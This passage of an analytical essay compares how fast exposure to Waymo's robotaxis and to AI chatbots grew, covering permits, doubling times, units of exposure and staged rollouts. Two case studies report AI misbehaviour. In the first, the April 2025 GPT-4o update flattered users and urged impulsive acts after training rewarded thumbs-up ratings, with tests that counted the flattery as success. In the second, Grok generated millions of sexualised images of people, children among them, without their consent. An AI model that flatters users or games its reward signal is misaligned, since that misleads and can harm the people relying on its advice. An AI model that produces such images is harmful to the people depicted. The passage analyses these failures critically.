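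The 30-day wait is also short, and it applies only once. Commissioner Matthew Baker wrote in a proposed decision of September 2026 that the wait is meant to give a fleet experience on California's roads before it carries passengers. The proposal, *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), would keep the current practice of not requiring another wait when a company expands its area or adds a type of road. Los Angeles's transport department had asked for a new wait in certain cases, such as when cars start using freeways. Baker agreed with Waymo that the reason for the rule no longer applies to a company already in service. The proposal has no legal force without a Commission vote, which could not take place before 8 October. A month after that date, the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Thirty days of driving without passengers might not have revealed the fault, but Los Angeles's concern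 about freeways looks sensible in hindsight.

The Commission's own review has taken much longer than 30 days on two occasions. In November 2022 it let Waymo carry passengers without a driver and without charging them, as the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* records. Waymo then made four applications connected with paid driverless service:

| What Waymo applied for | DMV approval | Application to the Commission | Commission approval | Days with the Commission |
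|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | – | 12 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 | 241 |
| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 11 January 2024 | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 42 |
| San José and more of the Peninsula | 17 March 2025 | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 54 |
| More of northern and southern California, and the Ojai | 21 November 2025 | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 198 |

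The commissioners had to vote on the first application, but staff could decide the later ones. Waymo was responsible for part of the last delay. It applied to the Commission within about a week of the DMV's approvals in 2024 and 2025, but took 68 days to do so in the winter of 2025–26. It supplied the additional information the staff requested in two weeks. The staff had the application for most of the remaining time.

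Permits clearly delayed paid service in San Francisco, and later in San Diego and Sacramento, but it is more doubtful that they held back Waymo's total ridership. California had 357,000 rides a week in September, about 70% of the half million that Waymo reports, or about half if the true total was 700,000. If the state's demanding rules had been the main limit, Waymo should have grown faster in states with lighter rules, such as Arizona, where it opened driverless rides to the public almost three years before it could charge for them in San Francisco. The comparison is imperfect because San Francisco and Los Angeles are large markets and Waymo's headquarters are nearby. Still, if the permits had severely limited Waymo, it would probably have put more of its cars elsewhere.

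### Waymo's own safety decisions

Waymo has at times cut back its service because of safety problems, most clearly when it stopped using freeways in the spring of 2026. It began returning to them at the end of July, more than two months later. Weekly rides in California fell from a peak of 330,400 in April to about 315,000 in June and 288,000 in July and August, 13% below the peak, then rebounded in September. The timing is consistent with the freeway pause causing the drop, though Hubbard does not attribute all of it to the pause.

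The second halt began on 11 November, when the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways after its cars had repeatedly driven into closed construction zones. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that within a week Waymo had stopped freeway rides everywhere else it offered them, including Phoenix, although the DMV's order covered only California. This voluntary halt cost the company business outside the state.

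These halts were too small to explain why Waymo is so far from a million rides a week. Reversing the entire 13% summer drop in California would add fewer than 50,000 rides a week, and Waymo is several hundred thousand short of its target. Admitting riders gradually in new cities also holds rides down, but those cities are a small part of the total. Caution probably had a larger effect through decisions that outsiders can't see, such as how many cars to order before the software was ready.

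### Did safety limit each round of scaling?

Narayanan and Kapoor use driverless cars as an example of how safety limits the speed at which a technology can advance. In their account, a company uses driving data to improve its software, which lets it drive more and collect more data. But it can expand its driving only gradually, because putting too many unproven cars on the road would be dangerous.

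During Waymo's first eleven years, from 2009 to 2020, the general public could not take a ride without a driver because the software was not good enough to drive alone. A lack of factories or money cannot explain the delay, since Waymo was owned by one of the world's richest corporations and could have bought a few hundred cars. OpenAI released ChatGPT even though it often stated falsehoods with confidence. An AI developer can tolerate that kind of unreliability in a chatbot, but it keeps a car off the road because a car can kill someone.

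The evidence since 2024 fits less well with the claim that safety limited each step of growth. Waymo's weekly rides grew fivefold in the eleven months to April 2025 and doubled in the next eleven. If safety did set a limit, it was loose enough to allow at least fivefold growth in a year. Growth also did not follow the safety record. The number of rides fell in the third quarter of 2026, although Waymo's reported collisions in California dropped to 201 from 291 in the second quarter. The collision rate, 6.0 per million miles, was the lowest in the seven quarters for which the Commission has published comparable data.

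Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the collision rate is the wrong measure. California counts any contact, however minor, so the rate can fall while a rare and dangerous fault remains. The rate also left out cars that drove into closed freeway lanes without hitting anything. This is a good reply, and it suggests a narrower version of their claim, that in 2026 safety limited which roads Waymo's cars could use more than how many cars Waymo could run.

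The reported plan for 20,000 cars is the best available clue to what had been limiting Waymo's fleet. Stumpf describes the plan as growth from 4,000 cars to 20,000 in 14 months, which means adding more than 1,100 cars a month, about nine times the rate between June and November. Waymo's safety evidence did not improve ninefold in 2026, but that year the company raised $21 billion, got permission to use the Ojai for paid driverless rides in California and had a Hyundai model nearly ready. If Waymo had been holding its fleet down mainly for safety, it would have had little reason to speed up so sharply when the money arrived. Waymo might answer that it had already satisfied itself about safety after years of building the record behind the plan. In February it reported 127 million driverless miles, with 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. But if it was satisfied by then, safety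 was no longer what limited the fleet to a few thousand cars.

On balance, safety explains most of the wait before 2020, and the supply of cars and the money to buy them explain most of the limit on fleet size since 2024. The causes are hard to separate for the years in between, when Waymo was giving few rides, its software was still improving, and it could not charge for driverless rides in San Francisco until August 2023.

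The distinction matters because slow growth gives people time to notice faults even if nobody chose it for that reason. If a company grows slowly only because it is short of cars, that time disappears when the cars arrive. If Waymo does build 20,000 cars, the pace of expansion will depend much more on deliberate limits, set either by Waymo or by the DMV, which can cap a company's fleet in California. The freeway ban came about three weeks after the first reports of the plan. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim will look weak for fleets of this size if Waymo adds a thousand cars a month while its cars are still barred from freeways, and much stronger if it holds the new cars back until it has fixed the fault.

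## Measuring exposure velocity on both sides

Exposure velocity is the number of exposures per unit of time, together with how fast that number is rising. People who call a product's spread "fast" may mean that the number of exposures a week, E, is large, that E is rising by a large amount each week (dE/dt), or that E is rising by a large percentage (dE/dt divided by E).

ChatGPT's weekly use is far larger than Waymo's and grows by far more each week, but for about a year the two grew at nearly the same percentage rate. ChatGPT users sent 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and 2,627 million in June 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document* (2025), which summarises a study of OpenAI's own data. The weekly total therefore rose from about 3.2 billion to 18.4 billion, an average increase of nearly 300 million each week. Waymo's paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024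 to 250,000 in April 2025, an average increase of about 4,200 each week. By the end, ChatGPT had more than 70,000 messages for every Waymo ride, and its average weekly increase was about 70,000 times as large. In percentage terms, though, the pace was nearly the same, with messages growing 5.8-fold in twelve months and rides fivefold in eleven.

### Doubling times

A doubling time makes it possible to compare growth over periods of different lengths. If a quantity grows from N₁ to N₂ in a time t, at a constant proportional rate g, then N₂ = N₁e^(gt), and so g = ln(N₂/N₁)/t. It has doubled after the time T for which e^(gT) = 2, which gives

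T = t·ln 2 / ln(N₂/N₁).

UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 57 million monthly users in December 2022 and 100 million in January 2023, so its doubling time was T = 1 × 0.693 / 0.562, or about 1.2 months. Waymo's weekly rides grew tenfold in the 22 months from May 2024 to March 2026, so T = 22 × 0.693 / 2.303, or 6.6 months. ChatGPT's weekly users grew twelvefold in the 34 months from November 2023 to September 2026, so T = 34 × 0.693 / 2.485, or about 9.5 months.

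The last two results, which suggest that Waymo grew faster, cover different periods, and ChatGPT's includes several recent months of slower growth. If ChatGPT's period instead ends in late February 2026, close to when Waymo's ends, its final count is 900 million and its doubling time falls to 8.5 months. The table matches the periods as closely as the published figures allow.

| Period | ChatGPT | Doubling time | Waymo | Doubling time |
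|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 to January 2023 | 57 to 100 million monthly users | 1.2 months | – | – |
| Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 451 to 2,627 million messages a day | 4.7 months | 50,000 to 250,000 rides a week | 4.7 months |
| Spring 2025 to early 2026 | 500 to 900 million weekly users | 13 months | 250,000 to 500,000 rides a week | 11 months |
| Early 2026 to November 2026 | 900 million to 1.2 billion weekly users | 19 months | 500,000 to an estimated 550,000–700,000 rides a week | 16 to 58 months |

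In the third row, the figure of 500 million users for late March 2025 comes from Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion*, and the figure of 900 million for eleven months later comes from CTV News' *OpenAI says it has more than 1 billion active users*. The last row uses a statement ChatGPT's product lead made on 2 November, as reported by the investment research firm Sacra, because OpenAI's similar figure from September may have included other products.

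Waymo's fastest known doubling came at the start of its record. *Alphabet’s robo-taxi service hits a major new milestone after doubling ridership* (Mathews, 2024) reported that Waymo passed 100,000 rides a week in August 2024, about three months after it had announced 50,000. Nothing in Waymo's published figures comes near ChatGPT's doubling time of 1.2 months. ChatGPT could only grow that fast briefly, because at that rate a product grows about 850-fold in a year, and ChatGPT would have run out of people to sign up within months.

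Doubling times calculated over short periods can easily be wrong because companies publish round numbers. Waymo reported "more than 400,000" rides a week in early February 2026 and 500,000 seven weeks later, which implies a doubling time of five months. But Sacra puts Waymo at 450,000 rides a week in December 2025, and growth from that figure implies a doubling time of almost two years.

Growth since March 2026 is even harder to measure. Waymo's ride figure has not changed, so the only substitute is FutureSearch's estimate, whose low and high ends imply very different growth rates. The number of cars grew 16% between the June and November recalls, a doubling time of about 23 months. Driverless miles grew from 3.9 million a week in the second quarter to 6 million in late November, a doubling time of about ten months, but FutureSearch points out that these miles include empty trips, testing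 and longer freeway routes. Exposure may therefore have grown slowly for riders in 2026, while for pedestrians and other drivers it probably grew about twice as fast as the fleet.

User counts have a similar weakness, since they miss any change in how much each person uses a product. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) measures both with records of households' web browsing. It multiplies the share of active households that used ChatGPT, a, by the average number of sessions among those that did, q, to get sessions per active household, v = aq. Between October 2024 and July 2025, v tripled. The increase splits into three parts:

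Δv = Δa·q + a·Δq + Δa·Δq.

The increase in households using ChatGPT accounts for 65.5% of the growth in sessions, and the increase in sessions per household accounts for 14.9%. The remaining 19.6% comes from the two combined, because the new households also used ChatGPT more than users had at the start. These percentages imply that the share of households grew about 2.3-fold and sessions per household about 1.3-fold. Counting only households gives a doubling time of about seven and a half months, while sessions doubled in under six.

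Waymo has grown proportionally faster than ChatGPT in some periods, but not faster than AI products in general. The web analytics firm Similarweb estimates that the mobile app of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, grew from 9 million monthly users in August 2025 to 157 million a year later, according to The News in Data. Its users doubled about every three months, as fast as Waymo's best rate, and from a starting base of millions of people.

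Percentage growth also makes the smaller product look faster. Waymo would need about 16 doublings to give as many rides as ChatGPT received messages in mid-2025. At eleven months per doubling, that would take almost 15 years. That many rides would be more than two a week for every person on Earth, so Waymo's growth will have to slow long before it reaches that number.

### Messages, rides and hours

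The most direct conversion compares one ChatGPT message with one Waymo ride. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), the study behind the message counts above, reports 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users in July 2025. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* puts this at roughly 29,000 a second. At that rate, ChatGPT received as many messages in nine seconds as Waymo gave rides in a week in spring 2025.

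A chatbot visit is closer to a ride than a message is, because a visit usually has one purpose, while a person planning a holiday may send twenty messages in one sitting. Sensor Tower (2026) counted more than 67 billion visits to generative AI websites in the first quarter of 2026, or about 5.2 billion a week. Waymo was then giving 400,000 to 500,000 rides a week, so there were between 10,000 and 13,000 visits per ride. This ratio compares visits to every company's site with rides from Waymo alone.

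Hours of use are the closest thing to a common unit for AI products and robotaxis. Waymo said in December 2025 that its riders had spent over 3.8 million hours in its cars that year, on more than 14 million trips. That is about 78,000 hours a week. Sensor Tower estimated that people spent 17.2 billion hours in generative AI apps in the first half of 2025, which is about 660 million hours a week, or roughly 8,500 times Waymo's figure. It projected 36 billion hours for the first half of 2026.

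| Comparison | AI, per week | Waymo, per week | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages and rides, mid-2025 | 18 billion, ChatGPT only | 250,000 | 72,000 |
| Website visits and rides, early 2026 | 5.2 billion, all generative AI sites | 400,000 to 500,000 | 10,000 to 13,000 |
| Hours in apps and rider hours, 2025 | 660 million, all generative AI apps | 78,000 | 8,500 |

The ratio for hours is probably too low. Sensor Tower also reports about 23 billion hours on generative AI websites in the first quarter of 2026 alone, so the 36 billion for the half-year almost certainly leaves websites out. How much websites add is uncertain because estimates of visit length differ. Dividing those hours by 67 billion visits gives nearly 21 minutes a visit, but *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, puts the average chatbot visit at just over 5.5 minutes in early 2026,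 up from 4.5 in mid-2024. The two firms behind the estimates may be counting different sites or defining the end of a visit differently. Depending on which estimate is right, adding websites would raise the ratio to somewhere between 13,000 and 25,000.

No equally good comparison exists for late 2026. OpenAI's public dataset, *Signals individual data* (2026), runs to September but gives only shares and rankings of messages, not their total number. If each weekly user still sent about 26 messages a week, as in July 2025, 1.2 billion users would send 31 billion a week. That is 44,000 to 56,000 messages per Waymo ride, using FutureSearch's range for rides. The ratio would then have shrunk somewhat since 2025, but people may well send more messages each now.

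Each of these estimates could be several times too high or too low, but all of them show that people use AI products at least several thousand times as often, or as long, as they ride in Waymo's cars.

### What each unit hides

These ratios don't measure danger. With 72,000 messages sent for every ride, the two products would do equal total harm if the average ride were 72,000 times as dangerous as the average message, which is conceivable.

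If Waymo's California rate of 6.0 collisions per million miles held everywhere, its 6 million miles a week would lead to about 36 collisions, most of them probably minor. At an estimated 31 billion messages a week, ChatGPT would cause as many harmful events if about one message in 860 million did comparable harm. A test would have to be enormous to rule out a rate that low, and OpenAI's usage data include no count of harmful replies.

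Averages also hide the small share of conversations where the stakes are high. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with signs of possible suicidal planning, according to Feedbagel's *OpenAI Data Shows ChatGPT Usage Shifting to 73% Non-Work Purposes*. With 800 million users, that is 1.2 million people a week. This does not mean that ChatGPT harmed them. But a bad reply to one of them could be as serious as a crash, and there were more than twice as many of them as weekly Waymo rides at the time.

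Messages also differ in how much work they set off, which makes them a poor unit for newer products. One message can start a long task in which the software searches, writes files and runs code, with a chance of error at each step, yet a message count includes it as one exposure. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely at work as elsewhere to have ChatGPT complete a task or create something. OpenAI's dataset leaves out company accounts and Codex, where much of this multi-step work happens.

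ChatGPT's user counts leave out people who use software that other companies build on OpenAI's models. Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025) quotes a speech in which Altman said OpenAI processed about 300 million tokens a minute for such software in 2023 and more than six billion in October 2025. Token use rose twentyfold, while ChatGPT's weekly users rose eightfold. Converting tokens into exposures would require knowing what the software did with them, but the difference suggests that user counts miss a fast-growing part of total exposure.

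Rides and rider hours are also incomplete measures. Waymo assumes an average of 1.5 passengers per car when it estimates avoided emissions, so 14 million trips may have carried about 21 million passengers. Waymo does not say whether the 3.8 million hours count each passenger separately. The average trip lasted about 11 minutes if they do, or about 16 minutes if they do not.

More importantly, both units leave out pedestrians and others who never chose to ride. Miles cover the risk to them but are too coarse a measure for some faults. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) describes the construction-zone incidents that led Waymo to suspend freeway rides in November. Road workers were most at risk in those incidents, and the exposure that mattered to them was a car approaching their closed lane.

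*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) covers both that suspension and Waymo's claim that its robotaxis crash much less often than human drivers. The claim can be true despite the suspension, because the danger fell mainly on a small group of people who work beside closed lanes every day.

Chatbots also affect bystanders. Someone may lose money to a fraudster who used a chatbot to write a convincing letter, or lose a job offer because an employer believed a chatbot's false answer about them. User counts miss both people, and message counts include the exchange but don't show how many people it affected.

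### When to start the clock

How long a product took to reach a milestone depends on the starting date. Waymo took 17 years to reach half a million rides a week counting from the start of the Google project in 2009, but only about five and a half counting from October 2020, when the general public could first take driverless rides. ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users two months after launch. Epoch AI notes that counting from GPT-3 would add only about two years.

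Measuring Waymo from 2009 and ChatGPT from November 2022 exaggerates the difference, because it counts the years of research only for Waymo. OpenAI took about seven years from its founding in 2015 to reach 100 million users, and Google's project took eleven years from its start to offer driverless rides to the general public. The gap is much wider when both are measured from public release, at two months against several years, and this is the fairer way to compare exposure.

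Epoch AI also considers starting with the transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. It cites Logan Kilpatrick's suggestion that Google was already using transformers in its search engine, which had billions of users, before the current wave of generative AI. But a model that helps rank web pages cannot invent a medicine dose in a conversation, so that earlier use reveals little about a chatbot's faults.

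A safety comparison should start from the date when the product could first harm someone outside the company. That is the first trip by a member of the public if exposure is counted in rides, or the first test drive on a public road if it is counted in miles, because other people were already using the road.

Doubling times avoid most of this difficulty, since they depend only on the two dates chosen for the calculation. Near a launch, however, the formula fails if the starting count is zero and gives very short doubling times if it is small. ChatGPT had a million users after about five days. Its doubling time from then to January's 100 million is about nine days, compared with 1.2 months from December's total to January's. The 1 million and 100 million figures may also use different definitions of a user.

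### Assistants switched on by default

Suppose a company adds an AI assistant to a messaging app with two billion users. If the assistant is a button that nobody presses, it exposes nobody to wrong answers. If it instead shows an unrequested reply to 1% of users each day, it causes 20 million exposures a day, even though none of those people chose to use it. An assistant can also affect people who ignore it. For example, one that sorts email in the background can hide an urgent message from someone who has never noticed the assistant.

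The sensible way to measure exposure to an AI product is to count the replies it displays and the actions it takes. User numbers approximate this only when the definition of a user requires some use. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) counts people as active if they sent a message in the seven days before the start of a month, so each had at least one exposure. The figure for Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, is less clear. The News in Data reports 117 million monthly users, based on a stock market filing that does not explain how it counts use inside X. Meta AI's billion users are even harder to convert into exposures, because they may include people who set the assistant off by accident. Each accidental use is still an exposure, but an outsider cannot estimate the total without knowing how many there were.

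### A new version in an old fleet

Exposure to a product and exposure to one version of its software can move very differently. At any time,

exposures to a version = exposures to the product × share of use on that version.

If Waymo installed new driving software in every car within a week, exposure to the new version would go from zero to more than 500,000 rides a week, even if the fleet did not grow. By comparison, Waymo took 22 months, from May 2024 to March 2026, to add 450,000 weekly rides to its service.

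AI developers' customers also change versions quickly. Among software companies that reach Anthropic's models through the intermediary OpenRouter, nearly all paid use moved to the newest model within two months, according to Epoch AI. Gemini 2.0 Flash's share of the use of Google's Gemini models fell from 100% to less than half within about a month of the first 2.5 models' release, though it remained the most used. For comparison, iOS 18 reached half of eligible iPhones in about five weeks and 70% in about five months. Customers in these cases could choose when to switch, which spread the change out. When a company switches everyone itself, the new version's share can jump at once.

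The November recall of Waymo's whole fleet shows how widely cars can share a fault. It followed 11 entries into closed freeway lanes, according to Hale (2026) in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*. Very few of the cars can have made those entries, but all of them had the faulty software. Exposure to the fault was narrower than exposure to the software version, because the fault required a freeway with a closed lane. Waymo could therefore bring exposure to the fault close to zero before a final fix was ready by keeping its cars off freeways, while still giving rides on other streets.

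A company can also keep a new software version within a given stage of exposure when its fleet is not growing, by installing it in only some of the cars. If Waymo put new software in one car in twenty, that version would provide about 25,000 rides a week, half as many as the entire service provided in May 2024.

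## Features and updates that reach existing users within days

A new feature can spread much faster than the product it belongs to. ChatGPT took about two months to reach an estimated 100 million monthly users. When OpenAI added an image generator to it in March 2025, more than 130 million people used the feature in about a week, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's image generation explodes with 700M creations in first week*.

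New AI features and model versions reach people within days mainly because of the installed user base, the people who already use a product when its developer updates it. New users have to hear about a product, open an account and perhaps install an app, but existing users have already done this. A new feature appears as a button in an app they open every week, and a new version of the model answers their next message without their having to press anything new.

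A new feature produces roughly N × s × k exposures in its first week, where N is the number of people who use the product that week, s is the share of them who try the feature, and k is the average number of times each of those people uses it. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in spring 2025. If one in twenty of them used a new feature five times in its first week, that would be 125 million exposures. A new product with the same use per person would have to attract 25 million people in its first week to match that.

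### ChatGPT's image generator, March 2025

Orosz (2025) describes the launch in *Building, launching, and scaling ChatGPT Images*, based on interviews with two of OpenAI's engineering leaders. They had expected growth similar to what followed DALL-E 3, an image feature from October 2023, but demand was far higher. The warnings and restrictions in this case were about computing capacity, not a fault in the images.

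| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March | OpenAI releases the feature to paying subscribers, then postpones free access, which it had planned for the same day |
| 27 March | OpenAI begins a gradual release to free users |
| 31 March | A million people sign up in one hour |
| About 1 April | The first week ends with over 130 million users and 700 million images |
| Soon after the peak | OpenAI restores its normal limits on use |

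The average user made five or six images, for a total of about 100 million images a day. It is less clear how many of these people already used ChatGPT. The 130 million figure comes from OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, and counts everyone who tried the feature. Orosz reports that 100 million new users signed up in the same week. If all of them made an image, only about 30 million of the 130 million were existing users. But the sign-up figure may be too high. It implies an average of nearly 600,000 sign-ups an hour, a high average given that the busiest reported hour had one million. OpenAI's weekly users also grew by only about 200 million between late March and early August. If 100 million people joined in one week, either they accounted for about half the growth over those four months or many of them soon left.

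Even if most of the users were new, existing users helped bring them in, whereas ChatGPT had no users to spread the word when it launched in November 2022. People, including the Indian cricketer Sachin Tendulkar, shared pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Anyone who saw one and wanted their own could get it from a free service that was already running.

### Capacity shortage as an unplanned limit

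OpenAI's shortage of computing capacity kept free users out for two days. The company then limited how many images a person could request in a given time. Within days, it also rewrote the image system so that free users' requests could wait in a queue until machines were available. Altman warned that the shortage could delay other products too, The Decoder reports.

The two days of paid access look like a stage in a rollout, because only one group of users had access. OpenAI's engineers told Orosz they were watching whether the service would stay up. They tracked system load and wait times, and dealt with problems in file storage, databases and the sign-up system. Their rule was to let the service slow down rather than become unavailable. They also described automatic checks that stop an image while it is being drawn if it breaks OpenAI's content rules. Those checks apply to each image separately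 and would have worked the same way without the delay for other users.

Orosz interviewed engineers who keep the service running, so their account may leave out work by OpenAI's safety staff, who could have been studying the images at the same time. But it shows that OpenAI lifted the limits when it did because it had found more capacity and made its software more efficient.

A capacity limit is therefore only a partial substitute for a rollout stage. It reduces exposure while it lasts, but it produces no evidence about harm unless somebody looks for it, and it ends when the machines are ready, even if nobody has looked. The queue is an even weaker substitute because it delays images instead of preventing them.

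Paying subscribers may also behave differently from later users. Use in India grew rapidly as soon as free users got access, so even a careful study of the first two days would have missed much of what followed.

Still, a company that has to hold users back anyway could turn the delay into a real stage quite cheaply. Suppose reviewers had checked 3,000 images chosen at random from the first two days. If a fault affected one image in 1,000, the chance of seeing it at least once would have been

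1 − (1 − 1/1,000)^3,000 ≈ 0.95.

Two days is long enough to find common faults if somebody samples the results and has the authority to postpone the next step.

OpenAI's engineers worked through several nights to end their shortage of computing capacity, and most of the delay was over within days. Waymo's shortage of cars held back its fleet for far longer.

### The GPT-4o update, April 2025

A month later, OpenAI changed ChatGPT for existing users by updating GPT-4o, its main model at the time, rather than adding a new feature. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

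| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Before release | Some of OpenAI's expert testers report that the model "felt" slightly off |
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | The rollout is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI decides that the model is not behaving as it should, and changes its instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version |
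| About 24 hours later | The previous version is back in use |

OpenAI finished the rollback about five days after the first release began. It took about three of those days to notice the problem. It first changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's messages. This took effect quickly and, by OpenAI's account, reduced much of the harm. The full rollback took a day because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults.

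OpenAI did not publish the number of people affected. Not all of ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users will have opened it during those days or used GPT-4o. Chatterji and colleagues' message counts for June 2024 and June 2025 suggest about two billion messages a day in late April, or about five billion between the end of the rollout and the change of instructions on Sunday night, including messages to other models. Most were probably requests that flattery could hardly spoil, such as translations. The serious cases would be those in which someone asked whether to stop a treatment or confront a relative and acted on the model's encouragement, a decision that restoring the old version could not undo.

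#### How the flattery got into the model

OpenAI trains a model like this partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, and the training system scores them and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct and safe and whether users like it.

The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresher data and memory, the information ChatGPT keeps about a user from earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably made the model more likely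 to agree with users. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

#### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI ran two main kinds of quantitative test. In offline tests, it gave the model fixed sets of questions before release. These covered mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, among other things, but none of the ones used in release decisions measured sycophancy. The company's guidelines for its models discourage sycophancy, and its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Its researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. They also covered high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide and health, but a model that agrees too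 much with an ordinary user could pass them.

The other test was a small A/B test, in which some users get the new version and the rest keep the old one. OpenAI compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between side-by-side answers, and how much they used the product. Users who got the new version seemed to like it.

Trying the update on more people would not have helped. Training had rewarded the new version for getting a thumbs-up, and the trial then treated a thumbs-up as a sign of quality. A larger trial would only have made OpenAI more certain that people enjoyed the flattery. The flattery must have occurred throughout the trial, but OpenAI's chosen measures counted it as a success. A short trial is also unlikely to detect harm that builds up over weeks, such as dependence on the model's approval.

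The expert testers came closest to finding the problem. They had not been asked to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone, but others reported that something seemed wrong. OpenAI chose to trust good numbers over those impressions, which it later called "the wrong call". The decision is understandable, since a company that delayed every release because a tester had a bad feeling would release very little. But the trial failed as a stage of the release because it limited exposure without producing a good reason to stop.

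OpenAI also made the fault harder for outsiders to recognise. It expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, and its release notes gave too little detail about the changes. A user who noticed that ChatGPT had started gushing could not easily tell whether the model had changed or only seemed different that day. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks.

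After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before release and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and give direct feedback. This would be better than the A/B test because volunteers can explain what bothers them, but people who sign up to test software may be unlike the people flattery harms most. OpenAI acknowledged that many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and that this had not been a main focus of its safety work.

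### Grok's image editing, December 2025 and January 2026

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, makes the chatbot Grok and owned X at the time. A user could reply to someone else's photo on X and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok's account would post the result publicly. The person in the photo could be harmed without using Grok or agreeing to anything.

The dates below come mainly from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) and AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). Both organisations are nonprofits that study online platforms.

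| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | xAI introduces a "Spicy Mode" for adult content on Grok's own website |
| December 2025 | More and more users on X ask Grok to undress people in photos |
| 28 December | Grok's account posts an apology for sexualised images of two girls |
| 29 December | Use of image editing takes off after X makes it possible with one click |
| 2 January 2026 | French authorities open an investigation |
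| 5 January | AI Forensics publishes a first analysis, and the British regulator Ofcom contacts X |
| 9 January | X limits image generation and editing to paying users |
| 14 January | X adds technical restrictions on undressing people |
| 20 January | People can still use Grok to make sexualised images |

According to AI Forensics, the misuse had been growing for weeks before X made editing easier, and users needed only simple requests, not tricks to get around safeguards.

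*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) dates the surge in use to 31 December, the day Musk posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini. The Center for Countering Digital Hate dates it two days earlier. The three New York Times reporters used data from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X, and found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, about 14 times the 311,762 it posted in the nine days before.

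Both dates are probably right. The Center for Countering Digital Hate counted 4.6 million images from 29 December to 8 January. Subtracting the reporters' 4.4 million leaves about 200,000 for 29 and 30 December, or 100,000 a day. The rest of the reporters' earlier total then averages about 16,000 a day for the week before 29 December. From 31 December the average was about 490,000 a day. Use therefore rose about sixfold after the one-click feature appeared and another fivefold after Musk's post. These increases are approximate, because the totals are round numbers and may come from different data. The figures still suggest that Musk's post had about as much effect as the feature itself, because it showed a huge existing audience what the feature could do.

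#### How many images were sexualised

The Center for Countering Digital Hate drew 20,000 images at random from the 4.6 million and used an AI tool to identify photorealistic sexualised images of people, which made up 12,995 of the sample, or 65%. Applying that share to the total gives 3,002,712 images in 11 days, or about 190 a minute. A separate process, with people checking the software's findings, identified 101 sexualised images of children in the sample, which scales up to about 23,000 in the total.

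A random sample of this size leaves little room for chance. The 95% margin of error on the share is

1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0066,

or about 30,000 images either way. The estimate for children is less precise because it depends on only 101 cases. Chance alone would allow anything from about 19,000 to 28,000.

Mistakes by the AI tool matter more. The center gives its accuracy as an F1 score of 95%. This score combines precision, P, the share of the images it picked out that really were sexualised, with recall, R, the share of all sexualised images that it picked out:

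F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The true number is the tool's count multiplied by its precision (P) and divided by its recall (R). A tool can have an F1 score of 95% if it picks out too many images (P = 0.905, R = 1) or if it misses some (P = 1, R = 0.905). The true total could therefore be from 2.7 to 3.3 million, even if the tool was as accurate on these images as on the ones used to test it.

The definition of "sexualised" leaves more room for disagreement. The center counted images of anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, including ordinary beach pictures, as well as images of people in sexual positions or situations. The researchers did not look at users' requests or the original photos, so they could not tell whether the person had consented, whether the original was already sexualised, or whether there was an original at all. Three million is a good estimate of how many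 sexualised images Grok posted, but not of how many were abusive.

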